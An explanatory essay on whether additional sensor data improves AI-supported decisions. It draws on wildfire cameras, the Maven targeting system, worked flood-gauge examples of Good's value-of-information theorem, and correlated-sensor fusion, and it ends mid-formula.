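# Does more sensor data improve judgment in AI-supported decisions?

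## From sensor readings to a decision

A decision-support system is software that gathers, filters or interprets information, or recommends an action, while a person makes the decision. Such systems date back to the 1970s. The early ones followed elaborate decision trees that specialists wrote by hand, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Developers now train them to find patterns in large amounts of data instead.

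Militaries, intelligence services, hospitals and emergency services feed these systems sensor data from instruments such as cameras, radar, satellites, intercept stations and river gauges. The instruments produce far more data than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Many buyers and builders of AI hope that it can process the data people can't get to, so that each added sensor improves decisions. Extra data sometimes does improve them, but it can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, and it can make a decision worse.

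### The chain in two working systems

A sensor reading typically goes through seven stages, from collection to action. An instrument collects it. Software or a person filters out whatever looks irrelevant. Data fusion combines what remains with readings from other sources into a single estimate or picture. Interpretation identifies what the result represents, such as smoke, a tank or a rising river, and a display shows it to someone. That person judges what is going on, and then someone acts or chooses not to. In real systems, these stages overlap and sometimes occur in a different order.

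California's wildfire cameras are a fairly simple case. ALERTCalifornia, a network that the University of California, San Diego runs with the state fire agency Cal Fire and other partners, had 1,211 cameras on peaks and hilltops in 2025. Each camera turns a full circle every two minutes and takes 12 photographs per turn, according to Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911* (2025). AI filters the images and makes the first interpretation by searching for changes that resemble a smoke plume. When it finds one, it alerts a dispatch centre. A red box marks the spot on the centre's screen, as the California Governor's Office described in *ICYMI* (2023).

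Staff work out where the plume is and whether it is a fire at all, since dust and passing clouds also set off alerts. The television station KESQ has reported that they compare it with other cameras, heat-detecting satellites and reports from people on the ground. A person therefore does much of the fusion here, after the data reaches the display rather than before. At 2:33 a.m. on 6 July 2025, an alert came in for a fire near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento, that nobody had reported to 911. The command centre in Grass Valley confirmed the fire and sent engines, and the crews put it out before it spread beyond an area 30 feet square.

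The cameras are useful but miss many fires. Cal Fire's territory had 7,553 wildfires in 2024, and the cameras detected 1,668 of them, about 22%, including 636 before any emergency call. A Cal Fire official gave higher figures for 2025 in SecurityInfoWatch, a trade publication, saying the cameras had sent alerts for 3,600 fires, more than half of them before a call. Even with better software, the cameras will miss some fires, because a camera on a peak can't see the bottom of a canyon.

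The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, follows the same stages on a far larger scale. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). NATO (2026) reports that its own version reached full technical capability in June. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

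The deployment at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents appear on one map. Computer-vision models search the satellite and drone feeds, label possible targets and put a yellow box around each. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, look for patterns over time in thousands of these detections and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. A person reviews the labels. Once the user picks a target, another algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through the same sensors.

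Maven's software combines the sensor feeds before anyone looks at them, so a commander starts from a finished map. The commander can still open the separate feeds, but a tidy map can give the false impression that it shows everything relevant.

CSIS reports large gains from Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its figures measure only speed, volume and staffing. To support the claim about judgment quality, CSIS would need to show how often the labels were right and how often analysts would have been right without the system.

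### Data, information and judgment

Marine Corps officials hope that a new Maven tool will move their service from "data-rich but information-poor" to information superiority, according to Terrill's *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026). Data are the readings themselves, while information about a question is whatever in the data should change the probability of an answer. Ten thousand photographs of an empty hillside are a lot of data but hold no information about whether a dam in the next valley is failing. A judgment is the conclusion a person draws, with more or less confidence, about what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

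The usual account of situational judgment comes from the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, who divided what she called situation awareness into three levels:

- Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements in the environment. A dispatcher notices a grey column above a ridge.
- Level 2 is comprehension of the current situation. The dispatcher understands that the column is a wildfire in dry grass, upwind of a village.
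- Level 3 is projection of future status. The dispatcher expects the fire to reach the village road by evening.

Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, so a person can look at a screen that shows every relevant fact and still not get past level 1.

Detection software, like the smoke cameras, helps mainly with perception. Projection is harder, and how much harder depends on the subject. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out that weather forecasters can predict reliably only about a week ahead, despite long records, plenty of instruments and well-understood physics. Human decisions are more complex and much harder to observe, so forecasts of an uprising or an attack deserve more suspicion than forecasts of rain.

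Knowing the situation well also doesn't settle what to do. Patrick Roberts, a RAND researcher, makes this point about smoke cameras in Pineda and Peterson's *AI joins the wildfire watch across the West* (2026). After the AI correctly detects a fire, somebody still has to decide whether to send crews or just monitor it, where to send them, and whether to consider evacuation. Those choices depend on costs as well as facts.

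### A town that may flood

Suppose a river town has a 20% chance of flooding tomorrow. A flood that catches people unwarned would cause a loss of 100 units. For simplicity, assume that evacuating costs 10 units whether or not the river floods, and that it prevents the entire loss.

If the probability of a flood is *p*, the expected loss is 100 × *p* from staying and 10 from leaving. Leaving therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* exceeds 10%. At 20%, the expected loss from staying is 20, so the town should evacuate, even though the evacuation will prove unnecessary four times out of five.

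The 20% is a prior probability, the probability that the town gives to a flood before it takes some new piece of evidence into account. Now suppose that the town has a gauge upstream. Its records show a high reading before 80% of past floods, and also on 20% of the days when no flood followed. A high reading is therefore four times more probable if a flood is coming than if it is not, and this number, 4, is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities, then takes one multiplication:

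posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. A high reading multiplies the odds by 4, giving 1 to 1, so the posterior probability, which takes the reading into account, is 50%. A low reading comes before 20% of floods and on 80% of other days, so its likelihood ratio is one quarter. This lowers the odds to 1 to 16, or about 6%.

| Gauge | Chance of this reading | Likelihood ratio | Probability of flood | Cheaper choice |
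|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not consulted | – | – | 20% | Evacuate |
| High | 32% | 4 | 50% | Evacuate |
| Low | 68% | 1/4 | about 6% | Stay |

Only the low reading changes the town's decision. The high reading greatly changes its judgment, but people were leaving anyway. The two possible posteriors, weighted by how often each reading occurs, average exactly 20%, so nobody can know in advance that consulting the gauge will raise the probability. A reading with a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the probability at 20%, however precise the reading was.

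Real forecasting systems could supply the town's starting figure. Google's Flood Hub covers 150 countries and forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead (Hunt, 2026, *Ask a Scientist*). One model estimates how much water will come down the river, and a second estimates which ground it will cover. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) describes how the river model combines inputs including satellite rainfall estimates, a rain-gauge analysis and two weather forecasts. A small neural network converts each input into a common format. The model then averages the available inputs, so it can still run if one is missing, and produces a probability distribution for each day's streamflow.

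In tests on 1,223 river basins, the new version's forecasts six days ahead were about as reliable as the old version's same-day forecasts in basins with gauge records. In basins without them, the gain was one day. These tests scored the mean of the distribution, but the town needs to know the share of the distribution that lies above the top of the riverbank. A model can get the mean right and still get that share wrong.

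### The case for more data

The Pentagon has been trying since 2019 to connect its sensors and command posts, an effort it calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. *CJADC2*, a page from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, promises commanders "a clearer picture of the current situation in the fog of war" and decisions faster and more accurate than the enemy's.

A 2026 opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that headquarters no longer lack information, but receive it from hundreds of sources faster than people can process it. Each sensor covers only part of the battle. Drones and satellites observe different areas, radar tracks movement, and signals intelligence picks up communications. According to the article, AI correlates these fragments, removes duplicates, highlights anomalies and builds one coherent picture. The commander still makes every decision, but with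 an understanding that is "richer, more accurate, more current, and more comprehensive", and with more attention left for context and risk.

Parts of this are plainly right. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, says that before such systems people spent about 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. Different sensors have different blind spots. Combining data sources has also helped outside war. Cohen and colleagues fed their river model several weather products because earlier research had found that this improved its forecasts. The article also doesn't rest its case on data volume alone, since it holds that the advantage now goes to whoever turns data into understanding fastest.

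Some official statements go much further. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian one on the prospect of "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". They respond that enough tosses will show that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but the next toss will be just as uncertain as before. They argue that an enemy's next move is uncertain in the same way, because no amount of watching an opponent at rock, paper, scissors reveals for certain what comes next.

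Without the military vocabulary, the argument from more data to better decisions has five steps:

1. More sensors give more data.
2. More data carries more information about the question.
3. More information makes the judgment more accurate.
4. Confidence follows accuracy, so that people and models become surer only as they become more often right.
5. The decision improves.

The town's gauge satisfies all of them. It adds a reading, the reading bears on the flood, and the revised probability is closer to the truth on average. When the gauge reads low, the town saves the cost of an evacuation that it probably would not have needed. But the example assumes that the town knows how often the gauge has been wrong, that the past is a good guide to the future, and that nobody has tampered with the gauge. It also assumes that the mayor has one number to read rather than four hundred, and is exactly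 as confident as that number warrants, which statisticians call being calibrated. Each of these conditions can fail separately. For instance, a second gauge bolted to the same bridge would double the data but add hardly any information.

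## When extra information cannot hurt, and when it can

The strongest theoretical argument for collecting more data is a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good. *On the Principle of Total Evidence* shows that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. The proof is sound, but only some sensor systems meet its conditions.

### The theorem and its forerunners

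Good was replying to a puzzle set by the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) retells in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A bettor is considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given many other facts about the race. Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence, and Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the one based on more evidence. Good answered that a bettor who looks at the extra facts can expect to win at least as much as one who doesn't.

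The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that remained unpublished until the philosopher Brian Skyrms came across them in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, using the example of a card lying face down. If the card came from an ordinary pack, the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3 in 13, but it may have a mark on its back, and perhaps only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Hosiasson showed that over a series of bets, a person who uses such details expects to gain at least as much as one who doesn't. Torsell writes that later work on the theorem has neglected Hosiasson's paper.

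### The proof, worked on a flood gauge

The river town from the previous section faces a 20% chance of a flood that would cost it 100 units if it stays, and it can evacuate for 10. It now has a better gauge, which sounds an alarm before 90% of floods and on 10% of dry days. The alarm will sound 26% of the time. The probability of a flood rises to 69% when it sounds and falls to just under 3% when it doesn't.

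The table splits the expected loss from each choice between the two readings. For example, if the town stays when the gauge is silent, it loses 100 units in the 2% of cases where a flood comes without an alarm, which adds 2 units to the expected loss.

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 2.6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| Stay | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Better choice for each reading | 2.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

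Without the gauge, the town must choose one row for all cases, and the better row has an expected loss of 10. With the gauge, it can choose the better cell in each column, which lowers the expected loss to 4.6. The difference of 5.4 is the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before deciding.

The same reasoning works for any table. Someone who picks the best cell in each column can't do worse than someone who sticks to one row, because the cells of that row are always among the options. In general notation, let the *H*ᵢ be the hypotheses, the *A*ⱼ the available acts, the *E*ₖ the possible readings, and *u* the utility of an act under a hypothesis, a number for how good the result is. Each cell of the table is then

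*f*(*j*, *k*) = Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) × P(*E*ₖ | *H*ᵢ) × *u*(*A*ⱼ, *H*ᵢ)

and Good's theorem is the inequality

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

The left side is the expected utility of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The statistician Leonard Savage, who proved his own version of this result in 1954, explained the intuition in a line that Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: "the person is free to ignore the observation."

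The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the reading. Suppose the town's gauge were much worse, sounding an alarm before 60% of floods and on 40% of dry days. An alarm would raise the probability of a flood to 27%, and silence would lower it to 14%. Both figures are above the 10% at which evacuating becomes the cheaper choice, so the town would evacuate either way. The gauge would be worth nothing to the town, even though it carries information about the river.

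A perfect gauge would cut the town's expected loss to 2, the loss from evacuating only when a flood is coming, so no set of instruments could reduce it by more than 8. The first good gauge already reduces it by 5.4. A second, equally good gauge with errors unrelated to the first's would reduce it by another 0.9.

Good's result concerns expected outcomes, so extra information can still lead to a worse outcome in a single case. In 2% of cases the gauge gives no warning before a flood, and people who would otherwise have been evacuated are at home when the water arrives. Over many decisions, the savings outweigh these disasters.

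The theorem can hold even when a reading is uncertain, such as a blurred photograph that only makes it more likely that a vehicle is a tank. The philosopher Paul Graves extended the proof to evidence of this kind, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, extended it to almost any change of belief. The main requirement is that people trust the change in advance. Someone who supposes that they will end up 70% sure of a flood should, on that supposition, be 70% sure now.

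### The price of looking

The proof assumes that the evidence requires no money, effort or time, that the decider revises probabilities by Bayes' rule using the right likelihoods, that observing something doesn't change it, and that one person decides, using a single number for each probability. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". The mathematics is sound, so anyone who agrees with him has to say which assumption fails.

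The first condition, that information is free, almost never holds, though this does little damage to the theorem. Instruments cost money, and so does reviewing their data. Good treated evidence already collected as a record, and consulting that record as another observation, worth making if the cost is negligible. The satellite imagery that one analyst would need 85 years to view is expensive to consult. Savage saw a similar problem with pure thought. Someone who followed the theory strictly and was offered a bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

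Defenders of the theorem correctly reply that these cases are outside its scope. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that "free" excludes every cost, including the cost of dithering. The value of information is still useful here because it is the most a reading can be worth. The town shouldn't buy a second gauge that costs more than 0.9 per decision.

Delay can be treated the same way. Suppose the gauge stays just as accurate, but the town has to wait for its reading, and by then the roads are filling up and a late evacuation prevents only part of the loss. If it prevents 90%, the expected loss with the gauge rises from 4.6 to 6.4, and waiting is still worthwhile. At 70%, the expected loss reaches 10 and the gauge has no value. Below 70%, the town does better to evacuate without waiting for the reading.

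### Wrong reliability figures and faulty updating

The town expects to lose only 4.6 because it believes that the gauge detects 90% of floods. If silt has built up around the gauge and it now detects only half, the town will still evacuate when the alarm sounds and stay home otherwise, but its real expected loss will be 11.8. That is worse than the 10 it would lose by ignoring the gauge and always evacuating. The two strategies break even at a detection rate of 60%. The theorem does not account for this error because it compares the options using the decision-maker's own probabilities, and by the town's probabilities, using the gauge still has a much lower expected loss.

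A town with few floods on record may not have good figures. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern show in *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004) that on certain prediction tasks with small samples, people who start from a deliberately neutral prior and apply Bayes' rule can predict worse than people who ignore the extra information, even when that information is relevant.

People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a reading even when they have the right figures. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth asks what follows if they suspect this of themselves. In the example, Ann will see one toss of a coin with an unknown bias and can then bet on the next. She judges that after a head, the chance of another is two thirds. At those odds, a small bet on heads, which wins or loses $1, has an expected gain of 33 cents. A large one, which wins $2 or loses $10, has an expected loss of $2. But Ann fears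 that seeing a head will excite her into thinking the next is over 90% likely, which would make the large bet look better. (Neth uses exactly 90%, but the two bets tie there, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.) If she puts the chance of getting carried away above 1 in 7, she should bet without watching the first toss.

Neth also proves more generally that a person who sees any chance of updating wrongly, and whose errors don't tend to favour the best act, should refuse free evidence when facing some set of options. This doesn't mean people should often refuse evidence. Ann, for example, should watch the coin if her risk of updating wrongly is below 1 in 7. But the result makes sense of some habits that look irrational, such as declining a blood test because a small rise within the normal range would set off more tests.

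Ahmed and Salow challenge the premise in a different way, using a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance locates the hand only to within one position. If it points at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer becomes two-thirds sure that the number is even when it is odd. Likewise, when the number is even, the viewer becomes two-thirds sure that it is odd. If the viewer is offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1, the viewer rightly refuses both before looking but always buys the losing one after looking.

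One objection is that people who glance at a clock probably favour the middle of the range, and looking helps them if they put 80% on the true position. Ahmed and Salow grant this, but reply that the problem returns whenever each neighbouring position gets more than 25%, and that nothing rules this out. The example matters less for instruments than for eyesight. Good's proof assumes that a person who looks learns exactly which of several separate results occurred. A gauge that prints a number meets this condition, because whoever reads it knows which number it printed, even if the number is wrong. The condition may fail when a tired analyst looks at a grainy image.

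Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle than "look before you leap", which is to make the act depend on the answer to a question whenever that is free. Nobody has to learn the answer. The town could wire its gauge to a siren and agree beforehand to leave whenever it sounds, so nobody would have to interpret the reading on the night. This would also deal with Ann's worry about getting carried away, but not with the silt, because the town would choose its rule using the wrong detection rate.

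Experts do make mistakes when they update their judgments on new information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions in some cases and contextual information in others. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own assessments. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

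This result is the most direct evidence against the theorem's assumptions about the decider. The radiologists could have ignored the AI or used it well, and either would have left them no worse off. Instead, they missed most of the benefit that the predictions could have given them.

### Observers who change what they observe

Skyrms illustrates another premise with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry. When the match is needed and he is asked whether he is sure it's dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. The test gave him accurate information but used up the match.

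A river gauge doesn't affect the river, but a patrol sent to find out whether a village is hostile may well affect the village, and a drone that people on the ground can hear may send them into cover. In such cases, a planner deciding whether to observe or stay away has to weigh the effects of observing along with the value of the information.

Extra information can hurt someone who faces opponents, because opponents can react to what that person knows as well as to what they do. Wheeler discusses an example by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players face a situation that is equally likely to be in either of two states, and neither knows which. Player 2's best move is to cooperate, which gives a fairly good payoff in both states. Player 1 can count on this and cooperates too, so each gets a payoff of 2.

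Now suppose Player 2 is told the state, and Player 1 knows this. In each state, Player 2 has a selfish move that would give a payoff of 3 if Player 1 kept cooperating, but would leave Player 1 with nothing. Player 1 anticipates this and switches to a safe move, so Player 2 gets at most 1.5. Player 2 would have been better off refusing the information, even though it was true and free.

With these payoffs, secrecy would solve Player 2's problem. If Player 1 did not know that Player 2 was informed, Player 1 would keep cooperating and Player 2 would get the payoff of 3. The harm comes from the opponent knowing about the sensor, so a military that advertises its surveillance faces this problem, while a flood service, which has no opponent, does not.

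### When the buyer and the user are different people

Good's theorem assumes that the same agent gathers the information and acts on it. Organisations tend to split these roles. *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring* (Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) studies a pedestrian bridge at Princeton University with fibre-optic sensors. In its hypothetical case, the owner decides whether to install the monitoring system, and a manager decides what to do about the bridge. Both are rational and know the same things, but they differ in their appetite for risk.

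With no sensors, the owner and the manager might agree on what to do. A reading can change the probabilities so that they prefer different actions. *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring* (Bolognani et al., 2018) had already shown that the monitoring system then has a negative value for the owner, who would pay to stop the manager from using it.

The flood town can have the same problem. Suppose its council accepts the costs used so far and would evacuate at any flood probability above 10%. Its mayor, who hates ordering evacuations that turn out to be needless, does so only above 15%. Without a gauge, the probability is 20%, so both would evacuate. Suppose the town then installs the poor gauge, which was worth nothing when a single person decided. When the gauge gives no warning, the probability drops to 14%, and the mayor keeps everyone at home. By the council's costs,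 the expected loss rises from 10 to 12.4, so the council would be better off without the gauge, even though the readings are reported truthfully and the mayor updates perfectly.

Good figures can hide this sort of disagreement. With the better gauge, the probability is under 3% when there is no alarm and 69% when there is one, and the mayor and the council agree in both cases. They disagree when weak evidence leaves the probability between their two thresholds.

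Verzobio and colleagues name two other sources of negative value in the published literature: competition (as in Osborne's game) and outside constraint. For example, a maintenance agent who must follow a regulation even when it fits the case badly may prefer not to have the reading that triggers the regulation.

### Probabilities that are not single numbers

Some philosophers and statisticians think that a person with thin evidence should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. On this view, free evidence can widen that range. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give an example with two urns, X and Y, each holding ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1.

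Before the draw, the probability of black is exactly 50%, because any extra black marbles in one urn are missing from the other. The bet has an expected value of 1 and is worth taking. Now suppose the bettor can learn which urn the coin picked. If it was X, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%, since X may hold any number of black marbles. The same is true of Y. Either answer therefore replaces a precise probability with a completely vague one, an effect specialists call dilation. A cautious bettor who judges each option by its worst expected value will now refuse the bet. Knowing this in advance, such a bettor would pay up to 1 to avoid being told.

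In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), the statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld argue that this sort of result matters when choosing a theory of decision. The only theory they know of that never permits paying to avoid free data is the standard Bayesian one with a single, well-behaved prior. Anyone who finds such payments absurd therefore has a reason to use precise probabilities. Neth disagrees, because Ann has precise probabilities and can still do better by not looking.

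Bradley and Steele defend using probability ranges by changing the decision rule. Their preferred rule excludes an option only if some other option is better on every probability in the range. A person who follows it never has to pay to avoid the evidence but is still allowed to, so the guarantee is weaker than Good's. Wheeler accepts the counterexample and concludes that the theorem covers fewer cases than most decision theorists believe.

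Ahmed and Salow find a similar exception for people who dislike both a low average outcome and variation between outcomes. They compare such a person to a government that wants incomes to be more equal. If the government sets the best tax policy for each state separately, it may create gaps between states that it would never have chosen for the country as a whole. Likewise, a person who picks the best act for each possible reading may end up with a riskier overall plan than they wanted.

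### Where sensor systems depart from the theorem

Some of these exceptions matter much more than others in practice. Evidence from almost any sensor system costs money or takes time, but a buyer can subtract the price and the delay from its value, as the town did. Dilation occurs only when people reason with explicit ranges, which few control rooms do. Cases like the unmarked clock are rarer still. Opponents react to sensors only in war, policing, intelligence and similar work, but they do so routinely there.

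Sensor users are most likely to break the premises about reliability figures and updating without noticing. A gauge's price appears on an invoice, but a drop in its detection rate from 90% to 50% can go unnoticed until a flood arrives without an alarm. Buyers and users are also often different people, as in any service where a headquarters chooses the equipment and someone else acts on its readings. A better sensor may reduce or increase any disagreement between them.

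Each of these difficulties grows with the number of instruments. A town with one gauge must estimate two figures accurately, the gauge's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. The targeting system at US Central Command has 179 data sources and requires both figures for each one, plus an estimate of how often the sources err together.

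## Redundant, biased and deceptive data

A hundred sensors can provide hardly more information than three if they tend to make the same errors at the same time. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent, unbiased observations that would be as informative as the actual data.

### Sensors that err together

Several gauges might measure the level of the same river, each with the same typical error. If their errors are independent, some gauges will read too high and others too low, so averaging the readings cancels much of the error. The typical error of the average falls with the square root of the number of gauges, so four gauges halve it and a hundred cut it to a tenth.

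Gauges bolted to the same bridge do worse, because the same debris disturbs all of them. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two gauges, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each gauge's error has variance σ² (its average square), then the average of *n* gauges has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

An average of *m* independent gauges would have a variance of σ²/*m*. The *n* correlated gauges are therefore worth *m* independent ones, where

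*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 10 sensors are worth | 100 sensors are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If ρ is the correlation between sensors, any number of them provides at most as much information as 1/ρ independent sensors. At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten sensors provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and the next ninety add the equivalent of just over half a sensor.

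Sensor data can be correlated for many reasons. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, two streams of measurements may share a source of noise, rely on the same map or starting assumptions, or overlap because one already includes the other's data. AI can add another source of correlation, since if one model labels the pictures from fifty cameras, its blind spots affect all fifty.

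Testing sensors one at a time doesn't reveal whether their errors are correlated. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, shows that two sensors' errors can have exactly the same spread and still be independent, or spread in quite different directions and be closely linked. Measuring the correlation requires recording both sensors' errors at the same moments. The 179 data sources at US Central Command form 15,931 pairs.

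### One camera counted three times

If the river town had a camera as inaccurate as its poor gauge, the camera would give an alarm before 60% of floods and on 40% of dry days. Like the gauge, it would neither improve nor worsen the town's decision, because the town would evacuate whether or not the camera gave an alarm.

Now suppose the camera's output reaches the town's software by three routes: directly, through the county's emergency centre and through a commercial weather service. The software treats these as three separate cameras. Each silence has a likelihood ratio of 2/3, so three silences multiply the odds of a flood by 8/27, from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 13.5. The software reports a flood probability of 6.9%, which is below the town's 10% threshold, so the town does not evacuate.

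The camera misses 40% of floods, and floods come 20% of the time, so in 8% of cases the town stays home during a flood and loses 100 units. This adds 8 units to its expected loss. The alarm sounds 44% of the time, and those evacuations add 4.4. The total is 12.4, compared with 10 if the town had no camera. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the town uses the right likelihoods.

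Two feeds would have lowered the probability to exactly 10%, where staying and leaving have the same expected loss, so the third copy causes the harm. If the three cameras were truly independent, the software's arithmetic would be right, and the town's expected loss would fall to 9.4. Real cameras are usually somewhere between independent and identical. If fog or glare forced all three to give the same reading on about one day in five, the town would gain nothing from them, and if this happened more often, the town would be worse off.

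Double counting does not always change the decision. If the town counted its good gauge three times, it would still evacuate when the gauge gave an alarm and stay when it was silent. But after a silence, it would estimate the chance of a flood at about 1 in 2,900, when the true figure is 1 in 37. Relying on that estimate could lead anyone with more at stake to the wrong decision. For example, a hospital that would lose a thousand times more from an unexpected flood than from moving its patients should move them unless the chance of a flood is below 1 in 1,000. If it used the town's estimate, it would wrongly keep them in place.

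### How engineers guard against repeats

The same thing can happen inside a network without anyone copying a feed on purpose. One drone estimates a vehicle's position and sends the estimate to a second drone, which has not seen the vehicle and sends the estimate back. If the first drone's software treats the returned estimate as a new sighting, it halves the reported variance. After ten exchanges with no new observation of the vehicle, the reported variance is about a thousandth of the true one.

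The engineers Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a remedy called covariance intersection. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the variances of two estimates, the usual formula for independent estimates adds their precisions, 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead:

1/*P* = ω/*P*₁ + (1 − ω)/*P*₂

Covariance intersection combines two estimates using a weight ω, between 0 and 1, which the engineer picks to make the result most precise. Graf gives an example in which each estimate has a variance of 1. The usual formula gives a combined variance of 0.5, which would be unjustified if one estimate were a copy of the other. Covariance intersection gives 1, so the reported precision does not improve.

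For a single quantity, covariance intersection never reports more precision than the better of the two estimates has. It can do better when the sensors have different strengths. Say a radar locates a vehicle to within 1 metre in distance but only 10 metres sideways, and a camera does the reverse. Covariance intersection then gives a position good to about 1.4 metres in both directions, while the usual formula gives 1 metre. Covariance intersection is less precise here because it allows for any relationship between the two sensors' errors.

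*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends sending only the difference between each reading and what the system expected, where possible, because these differences are closer to independent than whole estimates are. It also advises engineers to always compare a system's predicted errors with its actual errors. A lasting mismatch suggests an overlooked correlation, a timing fault or a wrong noise model.

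These techniques work best when engineers either know the correlation or assume nothing about it. Ajgl and Straka (2024) write in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* that methods for wholly unknown correlation are mature, while partly known correlation is still an active research area.

### Poor sensors in the mix

In an ideal calculation, a poor sensor does no harm because it gets little weight. If two independent river gauges have typical errors of 1 cm and 3 cm, the best combination gives nine tenths of the weight to the good gauge and has a typical error of 0.95 cm. A plain average has a typical error of 1.6 cm, much worse than the good gauge alone.

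Choosing the right weights requires knowing the poor gauge's typical error. If the engineers think it is 2 cm, they will give the gauge a fifth of the weight, and the combined estimate will be no better than the good gauge alone. If they think it is even smaller, adding the gauge will make the estimate worse. Even with the right weights, adding it would have reduced the estimate's typical error by only 5%.

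Hall and Llinas (2001) warn in the *Handbook of Multisensor Data Fusion* that missing or incorrect information about sensor performance can corrupt even very sophisticated algorithms, and that there is no "magic approach". The handbook's final chapter on system design, David Hall and Alan Steinberg's *Dirty Secrets in Multisensor Data Fusion*, describes where the field's methods broke down. Tracking was relatively easy when a few widely separated targets moved along predictable paths, but much harder when targets were close together or manoeuvring, when clutter distorted the signals, or when the sensors were not independent. Identifying a target required features unique to its type, and either an accurate model of those features or a very large set of training examples.

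Hall and Steinberg were more critical of software meant to interpret a whole situation, such as how enemy units related to one another. Researchers had built many prototypes, but few entered service, and Hall and Steinberg called the available models of human reasoning "pathetic". Much of this predates today's AI, but fusion engineers still struggle with dependent sensors 25 years later.

Frederick Daum of the defence company Raytheon expects substantial gains from fusion but lists several practical obstacles. One is leftover bias between sensors. If the north alignment of two radars differs by half a degree, a plane 100 km away appears in two places almost 900 metres apart, and the software may show two planes. Another is matching reports to objects, since assigning a report to the wrong plane spoils the tracks of both planes. Some errors also drift slowly instead of varying at random, so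 averaging many readings doesn't remove them.

### Large samples with a small bias

Redundant readings make an estimate look more precise than it is, but they don't push it in a particular direction. A biased collection method does skew the estimate, and collecting more data the same way won't correct it. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows how large the resulting error can be. The work began after a government agency asked whether to trust a 5% survey or an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population.

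Meng's answer is an identity that splits the error of an average into three factors:

error = *r* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

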